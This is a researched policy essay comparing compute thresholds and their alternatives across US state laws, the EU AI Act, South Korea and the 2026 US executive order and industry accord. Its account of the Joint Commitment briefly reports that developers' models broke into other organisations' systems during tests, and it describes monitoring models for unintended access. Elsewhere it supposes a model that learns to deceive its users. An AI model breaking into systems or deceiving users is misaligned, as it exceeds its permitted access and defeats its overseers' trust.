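New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first broader than SB 53 but ended up close to it. The version that the state senate approved in June 2025 used the same tests as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, and had a second tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks legislators added this tier because DeepSeek-R1 had shown that a developer could build a strong model cheaply. CSIS also points out that, because the tier named only one technique, the law would have missed a small, dangerous model made by another method.

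The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no distillation tier. According to CSIS, it adopts California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen find it very similar to SB 53, but stricter in that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and write more detailed safety frameworks. It is weaker in one respect, because legislators removed the whistleblower protections in an earlier version.

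Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026, when CSIS completed its comparison. The bill protects whistleblowers and follows California's timetable for reporting incidents, which allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The main difference is that SB 315 requires developers to have an independent party evaluate their models. Legislators in California and New York included such a requirement in their bills but later removed it. It met fierce opposition in New York, and both states ended up requiring developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

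Outside evaluation is arguably the most important of these differences when a compute threshold is used as a filter, because a filter relies on the tests that follow it. In California and New York, the company conducts or commissions the assessment and describes it publicly. Illinois has an outside party examine the model, though the value of that examination depends on how much access the evaluators get.

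A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would set its thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent at least $100 million on compute for its models over the previous year. Because the second threshold counts a year of spending, the bill could cover a company whose final training run was cheap but followed hundreds of expensive experiments. The bill was still at an early stage when CSIS described it.

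### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission can assess with benchmarks and other tools. The law presumes that a model has those capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The Commission's official page *Article 51* contains these rules, with the text as amended in July 2026. The total is cumulative and, under recital 111, includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so developers cannot keep a model below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

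The Act allows for its presumption of systemic risk to be wrong in either direction. A developer notifying the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *Article 52* requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated", so the burden of proof is on the developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the two weeks can start well before the training run ends.

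The second remedy is designation, which lets the Commission place a model in the class whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the compute used for training, with benchmark results and the number of users further down. Designation can cover small models with dangerous abilities, including distilled ones, which the American state laws cannot reach. But someone has to notice the model first, and a developer cannot use the criteria to determine in advance whether its model will qualify, as it could with a FLOP count.

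CSIS describes a lighter tier below this class, starting at 10^23 FLOP, in which developers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

### What the European duties involve

A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out. The Act's wording is broad, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

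Under the code, companies assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's law has no equivalent category for harmful manipulation. Companies should give independent evaluators access to each new frontier model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days before release. Companies have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days to report a death.

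Following the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Only official technical standards would create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission expects to begin with technical discussions and to use these powers only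 if discussions fail.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer keeps for internal use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume unreleased models are exempt. California's law avoids much of this problem because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

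### Changes to the European rules in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law came into force on 27 July, and its most important effect was to postpone the duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Those duties depend on what people use a system for, such as deciding whom to hire, and belong to a different part of the Act from the threshold. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, concludes that the amendments left the Act's overall structure alone.

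France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the code of practice, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It preferred this to reopening the question in the Omnibus.

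The Act's drafters expected such revisions. Recital 111 (also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) calls for an "initial" threshold that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP.

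The price of compute partly explains the pressure. On Clark's assumptions, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million before allowing for failures, an amount many companies can afford. A threshold that once covered only a few leading developers will therefore apply to more and more firms behind the frontier unless the Commission raises it. Raising it would exempt those firms from the duties, but the Commission would then have to rely more on designation to catch dangerous models trained with less compute.

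### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems reach a threshold of cumulative training compute, which the enforcement decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. The Ministry of Science and ICT can further narrow the systems covered according to how advanced and how risky they are. Because the threshold is set by decree, the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly.

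A company whose system is above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on these measures. It does not need permission to train a model. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. A fine that small would hardly deter a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so compliance depends mostly on companies' willingness to cooperate with the ministry.

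The table compares the compute thresholds and who has the power to change them.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Report training, security measures and test results; report clusters | Commerce Department | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
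| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Safety measures and shutdown ability for developers; customer checks by cluster operators | A state agency, from 2027 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; stricter tier above $500 million in revenue | Report incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | State legislature | In force |
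| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, which developers can rebut; the Commission can designate other models | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity | European Commission, by delegated act | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
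| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria from the ministry | Manage risks, monitor incidents and report to the ministry | Government, by decree | In force, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

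## The case against: regulate capabilities, uses or developers instead

Many critics of compute thresholds accept that governments should oversee the most capable AI, but object to using training compute to decide which models or companies the rules cover. Some think compute is a poor measure of danger, and others think using it falsely reassures the public. Other critics worry less about the measurement than about who pays for the rules and who gains power from them.

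### Compute as a measure of risk

Compute thresholds are based on the assumptions that more compute makes a model more capable and that more capability makes it more dangerous. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, questioned both in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published the same month, presents her argument for policymakers.

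On the first assumption, Hooker points out that better data, fine-tuning and new model designs can improve a model without more training compute. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. But these comparisons are based on parameters, while the legal thresholds are based on training operations, which also depend on the amount of training text. The large models in her examples were also well behind the best of their time. Her evidence shows that larger models are not always better, but it doesn't show that the most capable models come from small training runs.

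Hooker thinks the second assumption fails because two models can have the same FLOP total when only one has had safety training. Cohere likens a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without asking whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a live wire. According to the primer, thresholds work in medicine, where research has tied measures such as low birth weight directly to harm. Hooker found no such justification for 10^25 or 10^26. She also points to xTrimoPGLM, which had already exceeded the one specialised threshold, 10^23 operations for biological models, by a factor of six without appearing much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

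Cohere had a commercial interest in this debate because it sells language models. According to the primer, thresholds could heavily burden multilingual models, one of Cohere's specialities. This interest is not a reason to dismiss the evidence, much of which comes from published research by others. But the essay and the primer both present Cohere's case, so they are not independent of each other.

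Others restated the objection after reasoning models appeared. Caputo (2025) argued that regulators had counted on companies to keep scaling up pre-training, which made progress easy to track and roughly predictable, and that this period was ending. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, drew a similar lesson from DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the fullest version in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written before Dean Ball joined the White House's science office. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered. They add that hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, might be as dangerous working together as one large model.

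They also doubt that any clear definition of training compute can last. A law has to specify whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, the law must specify whether it covers a smaller model built to that design. *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post that defends compute as a measure, counters that a run of 10^26 FLOP either happened or did not, but that is true only once the law has answered such questions. California and the EU have since answered some of them by counting compute used after pre-training. Their rules therefore count the reinforcement learning used to train models like o1, but not the extra compute that such models use to answer each question.

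In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warned that compute thresholds could make models worse. A developer might stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation and release a model with errors and biases that more training would have removed.

Advocates concede that compute is an imprecise measure but defend it as a first filter, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) does. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Heim and Koessler call it "misguided" to debate whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. The remaining dispute is mostly over two factual questions, how many dangerous models a given threshold would miss and how often regulators would have to change it.

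### False security and the SB 1047 veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

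These two complaints call for different remedies. The law should cover more models if small ones can be as dangerous as large ones, and demand less of developers if many uses of large models are harmless. Newsom did not name a small model that posed a catastrophic risk, or give evidence that the bill would make people complacent. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

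The bill's sponsor, Senator Wiener, replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. He thought incomplete coverage was better than none. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against regulating use instead. He said such rules let companies build unsafe systems first, and governments then have no way to enforce restrictions on users, let alone on the systems. CSIS suggests that a procedure for bringing smaller developers under the law could have eased Newsom's concern.

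Newsom later accepted a compute threshold. After the veto he convened a group of experts, whose final report described training compute as possibly the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). He then signed SB 53, which kept the rejected bill's compute threshold but imposed lighter duties. The burden of the duties may therefore have mattered to him at least as much as the threshold. Legislators also addressed his worry about small models in *California SB 53* (2025), where they acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

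This dispute is partly about the factual question of whether small models can cause a catastrophe, and partly about priorities. Cohere fears that thresholds will divert safety staff from bias and misinformation, which already harm people, to risks that it calls hypothetical. Someone who gives more weight to a small chance of mass casualties could accept all of Cohere's evidence and still want thresholds.

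### Cost, large firms and state power

The argument that thresholds favour large companies comes partly from investors. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) wrote *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial stake in AI start-ups. They argue that large companies can more easily afford lawyers and audits, and that a threshold based on compute or training cost will not spare small companies, because a start-up has to train expensive models to compete, often long before it earns much.

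Appenzeller and Perault see a particular problem for developers who build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek made one of its small models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the written reasoning of its own larger model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the total approaches $1 billion with all related research at both companies included. A start-up working this way might take on legal duties because of what other companies spent, and might be unable to find out how much that was. The same problem arises with a cumulative FLOP count.

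Advocates answer that a high threshold automatically exempts small firms. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, also makes this argument. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in compute.

That protection lasts only if the threshold rises as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. The objection is therefore stronger against the EU's threshold than against the American ones, and strongest against any threshold that legislators set and don't update.

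Other critics would object even if compute measured danger perfectly. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard warned that strict controls on frontier models could do more harm than they prevent. He feared that they would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the models, and noted that many supporters of such controls had ties to OpenAI and Google. Ball, who worries more about the state, wrote in a comment on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that requiring approval for models above a compute threshold risks "creating a central planning agency".

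This applies to licences and caps much more than to reporting. California, the EU and South Korea let companies train models above their thresholds without permission. A different trigger would not remove the danger either. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the duties attached to their own preferred trigger could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. How much to trust a government with such powers, compared with the companies it would supervise, is largely a question of values.

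Reporting requirements also raise legal objections in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, so companies could challenge a duty to disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's experts, finds that courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is modest. A FLOP total should pass that test more easily than a company's opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe. On trade secrets, the report argues that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know and can give more sensitive details to the government alone, provided it keeps them secure.

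American law also makes thresholds harder to update. The Institute for Law & AI argues that every threshold will become obsolete and that governments must be able to revise it quickly. But its *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency that does so may face a lawsuit. Courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, and under the "major questions" doctrine they expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which relied on the Defense Production Act, would have been open to such a challenge. Congress could reduce the risk by writing a threshold into law and stating who may change it.

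### What could replace a compute threshold

Critics have proposed regulatory triggers based on what a model can do, how people use it, or who develops it. Each requires different information, some of which is available only after training or release.

| Trigger | Example | Information needed | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | Planned model size and data, or chip records | Before training |
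| Capability | A score in the top few per cent on regularly updated tests | Access to a working model and agreed tests | Late in training or afterwards |
| Use | An AI system that substantially influences decisions on jobs, loans or healthcare | What each customer does with the system | When a customer adopts it |
| Research spending | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI | Company budgets and accounts | Before training |
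| Revenue | More than $500 million in the previous year | Company accounts | After the company has made large sales |

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities could be a key trigger for extra safety measures, and Anthropic's safety policy links specific capabilities to specific precautions. Hooker and Cohere would compare each new model with others of its time, so the threshold would adjust automatically. The 2026 US framework also relies on a capability test, which covers only cyberattacks.

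Ball and Ramakrishnan object that dangerous traits will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also object that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that no test can cover every task, tool and setting a model will encounter, since some of the tools do not exist yet. It proposes continuing to evaluate systems while people use them. This would catch problems that earlier tests missed, but it could not prevent harm that occurs before release.

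**Rules on use** follow from the view that context determines risk. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) illustrate this by comparing a careful driver in a large pickup truck with an inexperienced teenager driving a small Fiat at 90 miles an hour. They want regulators to check whether a model's training data suits its purpose. A model trained on records from North American hospitals, for example, may fail in a rural African clinic. These checks would require companies to reveal much more than a FLOP total, and they accept that this raises questions about trade secrets. They would keep compute as a secondary trigger.

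Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, gives a more practical reason to regulate use. A government can control how people apply AI within its borders, but no single country can stop others from developing it, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can buy compute. The claim that anyone can buy compute is too strong, given how few companies make and own the most advanced chips.

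Rules on use can also be very broad. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Such rules are also poorly suited to some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users may be among those deceived and will probably not notice.

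Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves propose **rules on developers**. Their sample law would cover any company that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare this to bank regulation, where the institution matters more than any one product. The rules could cover risks that no single model creates, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable algorithm, and nobody would need to decide when an updated model counts as new. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but the law can treat related firms as one. California already adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

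The main weakness of regulating developers is that it could miss a dangerous model from a smaller company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to this problem. Newsom's experts also cautioned against developer-based thresholds because they might miss important companies. LawAI agreed that compute, combined with other measures, is preferable for now.

Appenzeller and Perault prefer a threshold based on revenue, since a company with large sales can afford to comply. Which companies are covered then depends on the figure. They criticise a Colorado proposal for setting it at $5 million, which would cover many start-ups, and speak more favourably of a Texas proposal for $100 billion, which would exempt even OpenAI. Revenue shows which companies can afford regulation but is a weak guide to whose models are dangerous, so choosing it puts protecting small firms ahead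 of covering every risky model.

A law can also combine triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, that one training run above 10^26 FLOP could subject a developer to rules covering all its risky activities, not just that model. SB 53 partly does this by combining compute with revenue.

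## Why the United States framework leaves out training runs

No federal rule in the United States imposes a duty on developers based on the size of a training run. Federal policy on frontier models rests mainly on three texts from 2026: Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June; an unpublished voluntary framework that officials wrote under the order; and a set of safety commitments that six companies signed in September. The order uses a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold. Officials test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and developers choose whether to take part.

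The order gives no reason for leaving compute out. Its design explains the omission better than officials' public statements do, because a government that tests models shortly before release can do without a FLOP count. Officials have often opposed heavy regulation of AI, but mostly on the grounds that it would slow companies down, and a duty to report a training run would hardly slow anyone.

### Compute in the earlier policy documents

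In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and told officials to write an AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. The plan's compute policies are meant to give America plenty of computing power and limit what its rivals have. They include faster permits for data centres, wider access to computing power for researchers, and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. Under the plan, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would also evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The plan contains no compute threshold and no duty to report a training run.

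In December 2025 Trump signed an order that, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI. The order also called for a draft federal law to override state rules, with a few exceptions, including one for state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". That exception appears to concern the building of data centres, not thresholds for models. California's SB 53, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, was therefore open to challenge.

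The legislative recommendations of March 2026 went further. Under them, Congress would set a single national standard and bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development crosses state lines and affects national security. Congress has not enacted them. If it did, the state compute thresholds would probably no longer apply, and the recommendations include no federal threshold to replace them. For the risks of frontier models, they suggest plans "to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

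By the spring of 2026, the administration had claimed that regulating AI development was a federal responsibility but had proposed very little regulation. Order 14409 changed this somewhat. Ropes & Gray describe it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

### How Order 14409 came about

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, at first only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order similarly provides for "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would receive a powerful model early and could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had a comparable one. The order does not mention Mythos, so the connection is an inference from its timing and content.

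Trump planned to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but dropped it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", raised concerns, according to a note by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The only other notable difference BGR found is that the signed order requires officials to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) through the Secretary of Commerce, who heads its parent department.

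Removing a compute threshold or a reporting duty from the May draft would have been a larger change than either of these changes, but BGR lists no such removal, so the draft very probably left out training runs as well. Sacks's reported intervention may explain why the review is short, but it is a poor explanation for the missing compute rules. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had gained little, since Trump signed "practically the same document" less than two weeks later.

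### What section 3 sets up

The order deals with frontier models in section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to produce a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) share the work of developing it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement.

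Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, who are chosen jointly by the developer and the government and receive it before everyone else. The government must protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against theft by its own staff. The order contains no procedure for responding if the test reveals something alarming. Officials could ask a company to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to make it wait.

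Clause 3(c) bars officials from treating anything in the section as authority to make a developer obtain a licence, permit or advance clearance for a new model. The clause covers the development of models as well as their release, so it applies to training too.

Section 3(c), however, does not obviously rule out a duty to report large training runs, because such a duty is not a licence or a permit. The order does not create such a duty. The clause also limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including the Defense Production Act, on which the Commerce Department based the reporting rule it proposed in 2024.

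The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release, though other frontier developers had no such agreements and the public learned little about the results. The new elements are the classified threshold and the choice of an intelligence agency to set it.

### Why the test needs no FLOP count

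A FLOP total is most useful before anyone can test the model. Order 14409 schedules its review later, when officials can test directly for dangerous hacking ability.

The order's purpose also makes the training record less useful. Apart from section 3, most of the order concerns the defence of computer systems. It sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. Officials who want to know which flaws a new model can find need access to the model itself, because they could learn very little about this from knowing that its training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

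A voluntary scheme can also use a vaguer trigger than a law can. A company that faces fines must be able to work out whether the law covers it, and a published FLOP figure lets it do so from its own plans. Nobody faces a penalty under Order 14409, and a developer that is unsure can ask. A secret threshold would be a serious defect in a compulsory rule but is more of an inconvenience in a voluntary one, though Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on it.

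The NSA director can revise the threshold at any time, without a vote or a rule-making procedure. This avoids the problem of fixed numbers going out of date as algorithms improve. A small distilled model that is good at hacking could meet the threshold, which would answer one of the most common criticisms of compute thresholds.

Despite these advantages, the order covers fewer dangers and gives the government later warning. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP would fall outside the definition if its cyber skills were weak, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would also have no right to know that a company was training an unusually large model until the company chose to disclose it. Before then, a thief could steal the partly trained parameters, or the developer's staff could begin using an early version. To address theft, the administration again relies on cooperation.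 A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on data centre security, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The order could also have used a compute threshold alongside the test to decide which models to examine first. Instead, it leaves that choice to the developers who volunteer. This may work while only a few companies train models near the frontier and all of them take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme would have gaps if a major developer declined.

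### The unpublished framework of August

Officials finished the framework at about the time the order required. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but would not describe its contents, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it.

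Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meeting, whose accounts Nolan (2026) collected for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that are "state of the art" and present a "national security risk". One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models.

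This reported definition differs slightly from the one in the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities and does not distinguish closed models from open ones. Both could be accurate if the NSA's test is one of several conditions, but nobody outside the arrangement can tell without the text. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the framework covers compute, because the administration has not disclosed its thresholds. The published accounts mention no FLOP figure and no reporting of training runs.

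Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. This suggests that the framework leaves out training runs, since reviewing early checkpoints would have given the government some view of training as it happened. The order had left room for such reviews by letting developers bring in models "under development".

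Another detail goes further than the order. During the 30 days, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail, and limit their own employees' use of it. Nolan notes that this may restrict internal use of unreleased models, which earlier governance proposals had often missed. But the restriction would last only as long as the review, and a company might have been using the model for months before the review began.

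### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Pressure for something stronger grew over the summer, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House on 29 September, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page document.

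Duball calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but most other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name can mislead because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

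Its four points describe layers of checking inside and around each company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from gaining unintended access to technical systems.
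2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four points concerns compute. They include no threshold, no reporting of chips or training runs, and no limit on either. The first point does apply during training, so the Joint Commitment covers a stage that the August framework seems to avoid. It also names biological and chemical risks, which the order's test leaves out. But each company monitors its own training and reports the results to its auditor and board, not to the government.

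The list of signatories shows that the document has little to do with compute governance. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, signed, but none of the commitments apply to it as a chip seller. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, although *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch. Both companies are among the five that own most of the world's AI compute, and any scheme for monitoring large clusters would need them.

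Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. It acknowledges that governments may eventually want to turn its measures into law. Participants interpreted that line differently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the document "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

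The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could in principle examine a company's compute records, but none of the steps due by these dates requires it.

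### The reasons officials gave

The administration's main argument is about growth. The order's opening section credits American leadership in AI to talent and to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also praises the removal of the previous administration's constraints on developers. On the day of the Joint Commitment, Trump promised never to stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Vance, speaking at the same event, favoured working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

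This argument is reasonable against licences and caps but much weaker against compute reporting, which would have taken companies little time under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. A better argument against reporting is that it would lead to stricter rules. Cooksey records a fear in the industry that even the voluntary review will one day become mandatory, and a government that already had a list of large training runs would find it easier to restrict them. Whether that is a reason to avoid reporting depends on whether such restrictions would ever be desirable.

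China is the other constant theme. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that when AI executives endorsed a slowdown in September, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". The argument again applies to measures that would hold American companies back while Chinese ones continued. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, doubted that the difference between Washington and Beijing was so simple, and contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

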